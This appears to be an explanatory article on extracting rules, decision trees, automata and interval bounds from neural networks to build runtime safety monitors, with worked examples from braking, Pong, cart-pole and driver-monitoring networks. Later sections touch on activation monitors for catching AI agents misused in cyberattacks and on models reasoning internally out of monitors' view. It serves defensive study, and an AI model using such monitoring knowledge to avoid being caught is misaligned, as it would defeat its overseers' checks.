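# Extracting and characterising the learned functions of neural networks for runtime safety checks

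## How networks store functions, and what a runtime check compares them with

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on example data. Engineers have built neural networks that find runways in camera images, control machinery and write text. Nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, or can read them from its weights the way a programmer reads source code.

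That makes it hard to show that a system containing a network is safe. One response is to extract what the network has learned, describe it in a form that people or other programs can use, and compare it with known dangers while the network is running. For a small controller, the description may be a few if-then rules. For a large language model, it may be a score for one kind of misuse or a few sentences about the model's internal state.

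### Weights, neurons and activations

The basic element of a network is the neuron, or unit, which computes a single number from its inputs. Suppose a toy braking controller has three yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 or 0: whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the car is going fast, and whether the road is wet. Its only neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, subtracts a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

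activation = max(0, 2 × obstacle + 1 × fast + 1 × wet − 2.5)

The car brakes if the activation is above zero. With an obstacle and high speed on a dry road, the activation is 0.5 and the car brakes. With an obstacle alone, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is 0 and the car does not brake. Training set the numbers in the formula, and they stay the same while the activation changes with the input.

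Practical networks arrange many neurons in layers. All the neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, and their activations form a list of numbers that is the next layer's input. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

Large language models use a design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer computes something from weighted combinations of the numbers on the list and adds the result back. At any depth, the list is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

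Because each layer adds to the list, its contribution stays there until a later layer cancels it, which makes the residual stream a convenient place to attach a monitor. But Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the list's coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so there is no particular reason for the 57th entry to mean anything by itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations carry rich information about a model's computations, but a human reader cannot interpret the raw numbers.

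### Two senses of "learned function"

A network's "learned function" can mean two things. The first is the whole mapping from input to output. For the braking controller, this is a table with eight rows, one for each combination of inputs. For an image classifier, it is a table of the labels the network would give to every possible image, which is too large to write out.

The other is a smaller computation somewhere inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a process that leaves different parts of the network carrying out different steps of an algorithm. Its example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A small transformer trained on this task learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying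 as a person might. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. The input-output mapping was ordinary arithmetic, and knowing all of it would not have revealed the method.

The whole mapping matters most for safety, since only the network's outputs determine whether a car brakes. The inner computations matter because they might reveal how the network will treat an input that nobody has tried. They are harder to identify, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so individual neurons and layers don't correspond to steps of an algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways of working around this. Researchers can break the network into components and ask what each one does, or they can start from a concept and look for components that correspond to it. Someone with a list of known dangers will tend to start from a concept, but breaking the network down at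 least offers a chance of finding a danger that nobody had listed.

### Hazards, safety cases and monitors

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the vocabulary of safety engineering, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk is the combination of the harm's probability and severity. For a runtime check, it helps to define a hazard a little more narrowly, as a situation or behaviour, identified in advance, that could lead to harm. The hazard must be identified in advance because a machine can only compare the network with something that somebody has already specified.

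In hazard analysis, analysts identify hazards and trace their causes and consequences. One standard technique is to ask, for each function of the system, what would happen if that function failed to act or gave a wrong output. Another is to apply a list of guide words, such as "none", "more" or "late", to each part of the design to prompt ideas the analysts would otherwise miss. The results feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt them. Feakins and colleagues think the developers have borrowed too little of the method. They argue that safety cases for advanced AI mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, whereas developers should start identifying hazards before development and continue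 until the system is retired. They also note that it is still unclear which hazardous events these developers should identify.

A runtime monitor checks a network during operation and raises an alarm when some condition is met. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classes monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which can trigger a fallback before an error does damage but don't improve the network itself. *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two routes to assurance. Engineers can put a conventional supervisor beside the network, so that safety no longer depends on the network, or they can engineer the network itself until it is trustworthy. A monitor that uses extracted functions falls somewhere between the two, since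 it supervises the network from outside but relies on evidence about the network's internals.

### Kurd and Kelly's safety criteria

What would a safety case for a neural network have to show? In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed four criteria, which Adler and colleagues were still citing sixteen years later:

1. The network's mapping from inputs to outputs is correct, meaning that it matches the desired function or a safe part of it.
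2. Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside a specified set.
4. It does not produce hazardous outputs, meaning outputs outside a specified set or target function.

The demand for repeatability is mainly about learning, because a network that keeps learning in use might lose a correct response it had earlier. Kurd and Kelly suggest that designers might allow learning during development and forbid it after deployment. They treat tolerance of faulty inputs as optional, depending on the application. For hazardous outputs, they have in mind fairly simple devices, such as bounds on the output or a monitor that detects behaviour too far from what engineers expect.

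Requiring a correct mapping is much more demanding than requiring the network to avoid hazardous outputs, because someone must be able to say what the correct mapping is. Engineers often use neural networks precisely because they can't. Dario and colleagues make a similar observation about operating conditions, noting that in most cases developers use machine learning because no complete specification is available. Kurd and Kelly relax the requirement by accepting a network that covers only part of the desired function, provided that analysts have found and dealt with all the hazards in that part. To require only that the network avoid hazardous outputs, one needs to describe those outputs but not say which of the others is best.

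Kurd and Kelly argue for extraction roughly as follows. A convincing safety case for critical software contains arguments from both testing and analysis. Engineers can analyse the code of ordinary software, but a network's function is spread across its weights, so they are left with test sets. These give an overall error rate, which does not show where the remaining errors are or whether any of them is dangerous. Without seeing inside the network, engineers can look for hazards only by testing, and it is difficult to argue that they have found them all.

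If the car should brake whenever there is an obstacle, the braking controller is wrong on one of its eight possible inputs, when the car approaches an obstacle slowly on a dry road. If the engineers collected all their test data on wet roads, they would measure an error rate of zero. An engineer looking at the weights would spot the fault quickly, because the obstacle's weight of 2 cannot overcome the constant of 2.5 on its own.

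The argument is harder to apply to real networks, and it may not fully hold for them. Dario and colleagues regard rules about neuron values as opaque and uninformative for system safety, which is why many monitor designers turned to statistical patterns instead. Kurd and Kelly addressed the problem by constraining the network so that its parts would have meaning. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) considers a network of this kind built from fuzzy rules.

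With large language models, the need to look inside a network has become more pressing than it was in 2003. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of the work internally. One recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Yet Lindsey also reports that the team is moving away from trying to fully explain a network's mechanisms and towards monitoring tools that could help within 6 to 18 months.

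### Decompositional and pedagogical extraction

Kurd and Kelly distinguish decompositional extraction, which derives a network's function from its weights and neurons, from pedagogical extraction, which uses only its inputs and outputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the pedagogical approach to Craven and Shavlik in 1994, who treated rule extraction as a learning task in which the target is the network's function. Andrews and colleagues introduced the name "pedagogical" a year later.

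Both approaches extract the same rule from the braking controller, "brake if there is an obstacle and either the car is fast or the road is wet". A decompositional analyst finds it by adding up weights. Obstacle and fast total 3, as do obstacle and wet, and this exceeds the threshold of 2.5. Obstacle alone totals 2, as do fast and wet together, which is too low. A pedagogical analyst feeds in all eight input combinations, records the responses, and fits a small decision tree to them, without looking inside the controller. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of the field, lists such trees, trained on the network's predictions, among pedagogical methods, and describes decompositional methods as approximating each of the network's units.

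With thirty yes-or-no inputs instead of three, there are over a billion combinations, so the pedagogical analyst has to sample them, and the extracted rule can be wrong about any case outside the sample. Kurd and Kelly therefore hold that pedagogical analysis cannot give a satisfactory argument for a correct mapping, since it is still testing, only with better-summarised results. Its advantage is that it works on any model, including one whose weights are secret. Decompositional analysis instead starts from the mechanism itself, but it is difficult to apply to deep networks because explaining a neuron in the tenth layer in terms of the input requires working through rules for the nine layers below it. According to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), with many hidden layers the rules quickly become far too complex for a person to understand, unless each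 one is exceedingly simple. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

### From extraction to a check

A runtime safety check that uses extracted functions involves four steps:

1. Extract: obtain information about the function from weights, activations, or inputs and outputs.
2. Summarise: turn it into something usable, such as a rule, a range of values, a score or a piece of text.
3. Link: connect the summary to a hazard that someone has identified.
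4. Check: evaluate the connection on each new input during operation, and raise an alarm if the condition is met.

In the braking example, the engineer extracts the weights and summarises them as the rule above. Hazard analysis has identified "obstacle ahead and no braking" as a hazard, and under the rule the network does not brake when the car approaches an obstacle slowly on a dry road. The check is a line of code that sounds an alarm whenever the obstacle input is 1 and the other two are 0.

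Mistakes at each step carry over to the next. An extracted description may not match the network, and the usual measure of the match is fidelity, which is how often the two give the same answer. High fidelity is not evidence of safety, because the network being described may itself be dangerous. A rule can also reproduce a network's answers perfectly even though the rule's terms have no clear connection to anything in the hazard analysis.

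### Stating a hazard so that a machine can check it

A monitor needs a condition that it can evaluate on numbers, so it cannot use "the car might hit something", although that is a reasonable entry in a hazard analysis.

The most direct statement defines a **forbidden region of outputs**, which the network must never produce, or must never produce in given circumstances. For the braking controller, the forbidden region is an activation of zero when the obstacle input is 1. For a steering controller, it might be any angle above a limit that depends on speed. Such statements are easy to audit, and mathematical tools can analyse them. They work only where the dangerous outputs form a recognisable set, and nobody can write down a numerical range that contains exactly the sentences that would help someone break into a computer.

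Engineers who can't describe the dangerous cases can instead describe normal operation and treat anything else as suspect. Dario and colleagues built three such monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked that the aircraft's position and orientation were within expected limits, such as a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way. The second measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image and flagged values at the extremes of the training data. The third compared the network's internal values with those recorded during its correct detections.

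Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images satisfied the stated limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, so if a network had been trained on all of them, some conditions it was never meant to work in would have counted as familiar. A bigger difficulty is that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. Earlier work cited by Dario and colleagues shows that networks handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones.

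**A hazard can be defined by labelled examples.** People collect cases with and without the hazard and train a monitor to tell them apart. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies this method to the misuse of AI agents for computer attacks. Its main test set contains 6,282 records of agent sessions, cut into 25,004 harmful and 91,585 benign chunks. A session counts as positive if it contains any chunk labelled harmful. Labelled examples can define concepts that no formula captures, which makes them the natural choice for language models. But if the examples leave out some form of attack, the definition doesn't cover it, and whether the monitor catches it depends on how well the monitor generalises.

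### Counting a monitor's errors

Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Imagine that a monitor has judged 1,000 cases whose true status is known:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of hazardous cases that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The share of alarms that are genuine is a separate measure, here 80 out of 125, or 64%, and it falls quickly when hazards are rare. All three figures also depend on what counts as a case. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets its thresholds on whole sessions, because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session.

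Lowering the threshold catches more hazards and causes more false alarms. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading, which *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses: the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it with S⁺ for the score of a hazardous case and S⁻ for that of a harmless one:

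AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, three hazardous cases might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The hazardous case scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one hazardous and one harmless case, so the AUROC is about 0.83. But if an operator can tolerate no false alarms on these cases, the monitor can raise an alarm only for scores above 0.7, and it catches one of the three hazards.

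The same gap appears in practice. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, Gao tested a monitor that combined activations with information visible from outside the model. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the positive cases at the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, and 74% at the threshold set for 10%. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* partly addresses this by computing the area only for false positive rates up to 10% and rescaling it so that 0.5 still means chance.

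## Extracting rules and small models from a network

The braking controller has a single neuron, so one rule describes it completely. To describe a network with hidden layers, engineers need either a rule for every neuron and a way to combine the rules, or a simpler model that imitates the whole network's outputs. Either way, they have to choose between a description people can read and one that matches the network on every input.

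### From weights to M-of-N rules

Consider a neuron with three yes-or-no inputs, again coded as 1 or 0:

activation = ReLU(2a + 2b + 2c − 3)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the usual name for the operation that replaces negative results with zero. The three weights are equal, so only the number of true inputs matters:

| True inputs | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
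| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The neuron is active exactly when at least two of the inputs are true. This is an **M-of-N rule**, which has the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". Written with "and" and "or", the same rule is "(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)", which has three parts. A 5-of-10 rule would have 252 parts.

Trained weights are rarely so tidy. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the early methods, describes how Towell and Shavlik dealt with this:

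1. Sort the weights into clusters of similar size.
2. Replace each weight with its cluster's average.
3. Drop the clusters that hardly affect the result.
4. Readjust the constants.
5. Treat each neuron as simply on or off.
6. Write the result as M-of-N rules.

A neuron with weights of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1 and a constant of −3 would turn into the one above, with the fourth input gone. To describe a whole network, the analyst gives each hidden neuron a temporary name, writes the next layer's rules in terms of those names, and then substitutes until only the inputs are left. (Some tools, such as Prophecy, keep the rules over hidden neurons instead.)

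Treating neurons as on or off can discard information that the next layer uses. The example neuron's activation, h, is 1 when two inputs are true and 3 when all three are. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(h − 2) is therefore active only when all three inputs are true. An analyst who has reduced h to "on" or "off" can't recover this rule, because h is on in both cases.

Corbett-Clark objects that such steps in decompositional methods change the network's function by an unknown amount, so the rules are a new classifier based on the network. Towell and Shavlik also needed networks built from prior rules, and they assumed that the hidden neurons kept their original meanings through training. Setiono extracted 16 rules that were as accurate as a network for analysing DNA, but only after pruning the network from 1,220 weights to 16.

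### The price of a guarantee

An extraction method can require every rule to agree with the network. Thrun's method, which Corbett-Clark also reviews, can start with a rule that covers a single example and enlarge it step by step into a box of input values. At each step it tries to prove that the network gives the same answer as the rule for every input in the box, and it stops when it can't. The check never accepts an invalid rule, though it sometimes rejects a valid one.

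Thrun extracted rules from a network that predicts, from five variables, whether the tip of a robot arm is above a table. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, but it took 10,000 to cover 84.4%. Corbett-Clark suggests that a reader can cope with about a dozen rules, so a readable set would have left most of that space uncovered.

According to Corbett-Clark, this trade-off is inherent. Part of the reason is that rules of the form "x is between 2 and 5" describe boxes, while networks tend to learn slanted or curved boundaries, and it takes many small boxes to fill the space beside a slanted line.

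### Decision trees from control policies

Pedagogical extraction trains a simpler model on the network's outputs, without using its weights. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) applies this to control policies, which choose an action in each state of a system. The simpler model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

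One could record the states that the network visits and fit a tree to its actions there. But a tree that makes one small mistake may end up in states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, VIPER, therefore works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it reaches.
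2. Look up the network's action in each of those states and add it to the data.
3. Draw a sample from the data, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. The sampling weight in step 3 is

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network controls the system from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total if the system first takes action a and the network then takes over. The minimum is over all actions. Suppose the network would earn 100 from each of two states. If the worst action reduces this to 95 in one state and to 10 in the other, the weights are 5 and 90, so the tree sees the dangerous state 18 times as often.

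Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an imaginary corridor in which choosing a policy by plain fidelity to the network would give the wrong one. The best reward is down a side turning near the left end, and a very slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network in every state but one, yet it misses the turning and earns nothing. Always walking right would earn nearly the full reward, despite disagreeing with the network almost everywhere.

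The weighting also makes trees smaller. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while an older algorithm without the weighting needed 7,967. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20, so gaining the last point took about six times as many nodes.

A simpler test is cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In the version that *MoËT* (2019) describes, an attempt ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 successful steps. Bastani and colleagues found that a decision tree with a single split achieved a perfect score of 200.

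### What the proofs cover

Trees are much easier to analyse mathematically than networks. Bastani and colleagues computed how far each of five Pong states could shift before the tree's action changed, which took under three seconds per state. When they ran Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, on a network trained for the same game, it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They also proved in 1.5 seconds that the cart-pole tree keeps the pole from falling too far, although the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

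These proofs are about the tree, and the network may behave differently. In a simplified Pong game, a 31-node tree kept the ball in play for the maximum 250 steps in all 50 test games. A solver then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed in others. They added one node to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses, but an engineer benefits from this proof only by installing the tree in place of the network.

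Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) prove properties of the network itself in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* by working backwards from its outputs. They choose an output, such as "push left", and look for the inputs that produce it. The exact set of inputs is usually too complicated to write down, so they compute a simpler region that provably contains it, going back through the network one layer at a time.

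For a cart-pole network with two hidden layers, the extracted region for "push left" is the set of states that satisfy at least one of two linear inequalities. The pole's angle has the largest coefficient in both. A controller that used only this region to decide when to push left also scored a perfect 200.

Dathathri and colleagues then checked a safety property: if the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are all within 0.1 of zero, the angular velocity is within 0.5 of zero after the next step. The "left" region contains every state in which the network pushes left, so they only had to show that pushing left is safe anywhere in that region under the starting conditions, and then do the same for pushing right. The check took about an eighth of a second. When they tightened the limit to 0.3, the solver found a counterexample in which the angular velocity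 reached 0.31.

This proof does apply to the network, but it covers only one step from a small set of starting states. The method also scales badly. On a toy problem, the running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, though only about linearly with the number of layers.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Its natural simple model is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each symbol. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract automata from networks that accept or reject strings.

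Weiss and colleagues use L*, a 1987 learning algorithm that needs a teacher to answer two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string belongs to the language, which they answer by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, which string it gets wrong. They can't test every string, so they build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's internal states into regions. The researchers then run the network on any string that the two automata classify differently. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L*. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and they split one.

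In 54 experiments on networks trained to recognise small random languages, this method recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. On one occasion it settled on a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. This can happen because the two automata can agree with each other without either agreeing with the network.

The search for counterexamples was useful even when the extraction failed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues never extracted a good automaton from this network. The last one had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. They suspect that the network had learned something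 too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

### A network built from fuzzy rules

Kurd and Kelly took a different route and built the rules into the network from the start. Kurd and Kelly (2007), in *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, define a "safety critical artificial neural network", or SCANN, whose behaviour fuzzy rules can describe. A fuzzy rule can apply partially. As an invented example, suppose one rule sets an engine's fuel flow to 40 when the shaft speed is high, and another sets it to 60 when the speed is medium. If the current speed counts as 70% high and 30% medium, a typical fuzzy system blends the two:

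0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46

This lets safety analysts set bounds on individual rules. Kurd and Kelly derive safety requirements from hazard analysis and express them as constraints on the network. In the example, the analysts might decide that no rule may set the fuel flow above 60. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the output stays at or below 60 even if learning changes the individual rules within that limit. Such constraints could make it acceptable for a network to keep learning in use, which Kurd and Kelly had earlier suggested designers might forbid.

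In 2005 Kurd and Kelly applied the SCANN to the control of gas-turbine aircraft engines, where learning lets the controller adapt as the engine degrades. They analysed the controller's safety alongside its development and tested it on a simulated engine. They report that the simulations illustrated its benefits and safety, and that it was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. A simulation by the designers is reasonable support for the idea, but it provides little evidence about engines in service.

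The bounds are also only as good as the analysis behind them. *Establishing a framework for dynamic risk management in 'intelligent' aero-engine control* (Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, 2009) points out that operating conditions can change in ways the analysts did not predict. A fuel limit that is safe for a new engine may be wrong for a damaged one. The paper therefore proposes managing risk while the engine is running.

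### Rules for the inputs that cause failures

Sometimes an engineer needs rules only for the inputs on which a network fails. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022), Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues extract such rules for networks that monitor drivers. Two of the networks classify the pose of a driver's head, and a third locates 27 points on the face.

The difficulty is that a photograph doesn't come with a list of facts such as the angle of the head or the position of the light. A simulated image does, because somebody had to choose those settings to produce it. The method uses this in four steps:

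1. Group the real photographs on which the network failed, according to which internal neurons mattered most to its output.
2. For each group, search for simulator settings that produce similar images, including some on which the network fails and close variants on which it succeeds.
3. Train a rule learner to separate the failures from the successes. A typical rule predicts an error if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees.
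4. Generate new images that fit the rules and retrain the network on them.

Fahmy and colleagues found 31 groups of failures and obtained rules for 26. Jewellery, which the simulator can't draw, may have caused the failures in one of the other five. They tested each rule by generating 500 images for it and comparing the network's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

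| Network | Random simulated images | Images fitting a rule | Real photographs, before retraining | Real photographs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, basic simulator | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% | 51.65% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% | 51.03% | 69.68% |
| Facial points | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% | 80.06% | 86.14% |

For 25 of the 26 groups, accuracy was significantly lower on the images that fitted the rules. Retraining on randomly chosen simulated images helped much less and made two of the networks worse, which suggests that the rules had identified real weaknesses in the networks. The photographs for the head-pose networks came from only two people, one for training and one for testing, so those results may not hold for other drivers.

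Fahmy and colleagues propose using the rules to estimate how often a dangerous situation will occur and to improve the network. Using them in a runtime monitor would be harder. The monitor would need to know the angle of the driver's head, which is roughly what the head-pose network estimates, so the car would need another sensor. Some rules would also cause many false alarms. If the network is still right on 79.8% of the images that fit a rule, about four in five of that rule's alarms would be unnecessary.

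### Using extracted rules as a check

Running an extracted tree beside the network and raising an alarm when they disagree provides only a limited runtime check. Because the tree was trained on the network's answers, a faithful tree repeats the network's mistakes and raises no alarm when they occur. When the two disagree, the tree may be the one that is wrong, as it was near the edge of the screen in the simplified Pong game.

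It makes more sense to compare the rules with the hazard analysis before deployment and program an alarm for any dangerous condition they contain, as with the braking controller. But this works only if the dangerous behaviour shows up in the rules, and a set small enough to read may well leave it out. Suppose the network does something dangerous on 5 of 10,000 inputs, and a rule set agrees with the network on 9,990 of them. All five dangerous inputs could be among the ten disagreements, in which case an analyst reading the rules would find nothing wrong, even though their fidelity is 99.9%.

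This objection seems decisive for rules that come with only a fidelity score. Giving more weight to states where mistakes are more serious, as VIPER does, makes such omissions less likely, and searching for counterexamples can reveal some of them, but neither method can show that none are left.

A monitor can avoid missing dangerous inputs by checking against a region that provably contains all of them. Dathathri and colleagues built such a monitor for a simulated swimming robot, whose network turns eight measurements into two joint torques. The hazard was a large total torque, so they computed a region containing every input within a set range that could produce one. The monitor's readings could be off by up to 0.1, so it raised an alarm whenever any state within 0.1 of the reading fell inside the region. For inputs within the set range, the monitor cannot miss a large torque as long as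 the reading error stays within 0.1.

The check raises false alarms because the region also contains harmless inputs, and Dathathri and colleagues don't report how many there were. Each check took 0.14 seconds on average, which may be too slow for a robot that adjusts its joints many times a second. The computation grows exponentially with the width of a layer, so the guarantee is practical only for small networks.

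## Bounding a network's outputs during operation

Before deployment, Dathathri and colleagues worked backwards from a dangerous output to the inputs that could produce it. A monitor can also work forwards while the network is running. It computes the range of outputs the network could give for inputs close to the current one, and raises an alarm if this range overlaps a forbidden region.

The monitor allows for variation in the network's inputs to cover measurement errors and changes that may occur before the next check. If sensors were exact and nothing changed between readings, it could just check the network's current output.

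### Interval arithmetic

Take a small network with two inputs:

y = 1.5 × ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂) + 0.2

Suppose that, allowing for sensor error, x₁ is between 1 and 1.2 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic carries the two ends of each range through the network, one operation at a time:

1. The sum x₁ − 0.5x₂ is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.
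2. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. Multiplying by 1.5 and adding 0.2 gives 1.25 and 1.7.

The output therefore lies in [1.25, 1.7]. If only outputs above 1.8 are dangerous, the monitor has proved that the network is safe for every input in the range. If the limit is 1.6, the monitor cannot prove this and raises an alarm. The alarm is justified here because the inputs 1.2 and 0.4 produce 1.7.

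Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, do this for a whole layer at once by tracking the midpoint μ and the half-width r of each range:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

W is the table of the layer's weights, b holds its constants, and |W| is the same table without the minus signs. In the example, the midpoints are 1.1 and 0.5 and both half-widths are 0.1, so μ′ is 0.85 and r′ is 0.15, which again gives a range from 0.7 to 1. Bounding a network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice.

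### Why the bounds can be too loose

For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. It finds that each term lies in [0, 1] but doesn't track that both depend on the same x, so its bounds allow for one term being 0 while the other is 1.

This matters because the neurons in a layer usually share their inputs. Like the region in Dathathri and colleagues' monitor, the computed range can cause false alarms but not missed dangers. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that some imprecision is unavoidable when a ReLU network maps different inputs to the same output, as most useful networks do.

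One remedy is to split the input range. With x in [0, 0.5] or in [0.5, 1], the same calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5], and with a hundred pieces the error shrinks to 0.01. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. On this range ReLU(x) equals x, so the expression simplifies to x − x, which is 0. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 edition of an annual contest for verifying neural networks, combines refined versions of both ideas.

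Neural network verification tools are usually too slow to run inside a control loop. A car's controller may act ten times a second. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give an example of a permitted benchmark that allows 3.6 minutes for each of 100 problems. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem, and point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic. Real networks use rounded numbers, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

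Training can also make a network's outputs easier to bound. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers on a mixture of the usual error and the worst-case error that the interval bounds allow, gradually widening the range of permitted changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their best model was provably right on about 32% of the test images when each colour value could shift by up to 8 levels out of 255, compared with about 22% for the previous best method. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with shifts of a single level, the figure was about 6%. This was the first such result on ImageNet, but a monitor that can certify only 6% of its inputs would be of little use in a vehicle.

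### Interval observers

Whether a controller's output is dangerous usually depends on the state of the whole system. An acceleration of 1 m/s², for example, is harmless on an empty road but dangerous just behind another car. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) therefore bounds the state with an interval observer, a program that runs beside the system and keeps a lower and an upper estimate of every state variable.

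The observer needs bounds on what the neural network will do, and it gets them from two auxiliary networks. To build these, Xiang splits the original weights into positive and negative ones. The lower network multiplies positive weights by the lower ends of the input ranges and negative weights by the upper ends, and the upper network does the reverse. For the small network above, the lower one is

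y_low = 1.5 × ReLU(x₁,low − 0.5x₂,high) + 0.2

which is interval arithmetic written as a network. The lower estimate of the state then changes over time according to

rate of change of x_low = A·x_low + f_low + Φ_low + L(y − C·x_low)

The terms A·x_low and f_low come from a model of the system's physics, and Φ_low is the output of the lower network. In the last term, y is the sensor measurement and C·x_low is the measurement expected if the lower estimate were correct. L sets how strongly the difference between them corrects the estimate. The upper estimate follows a matching equation.

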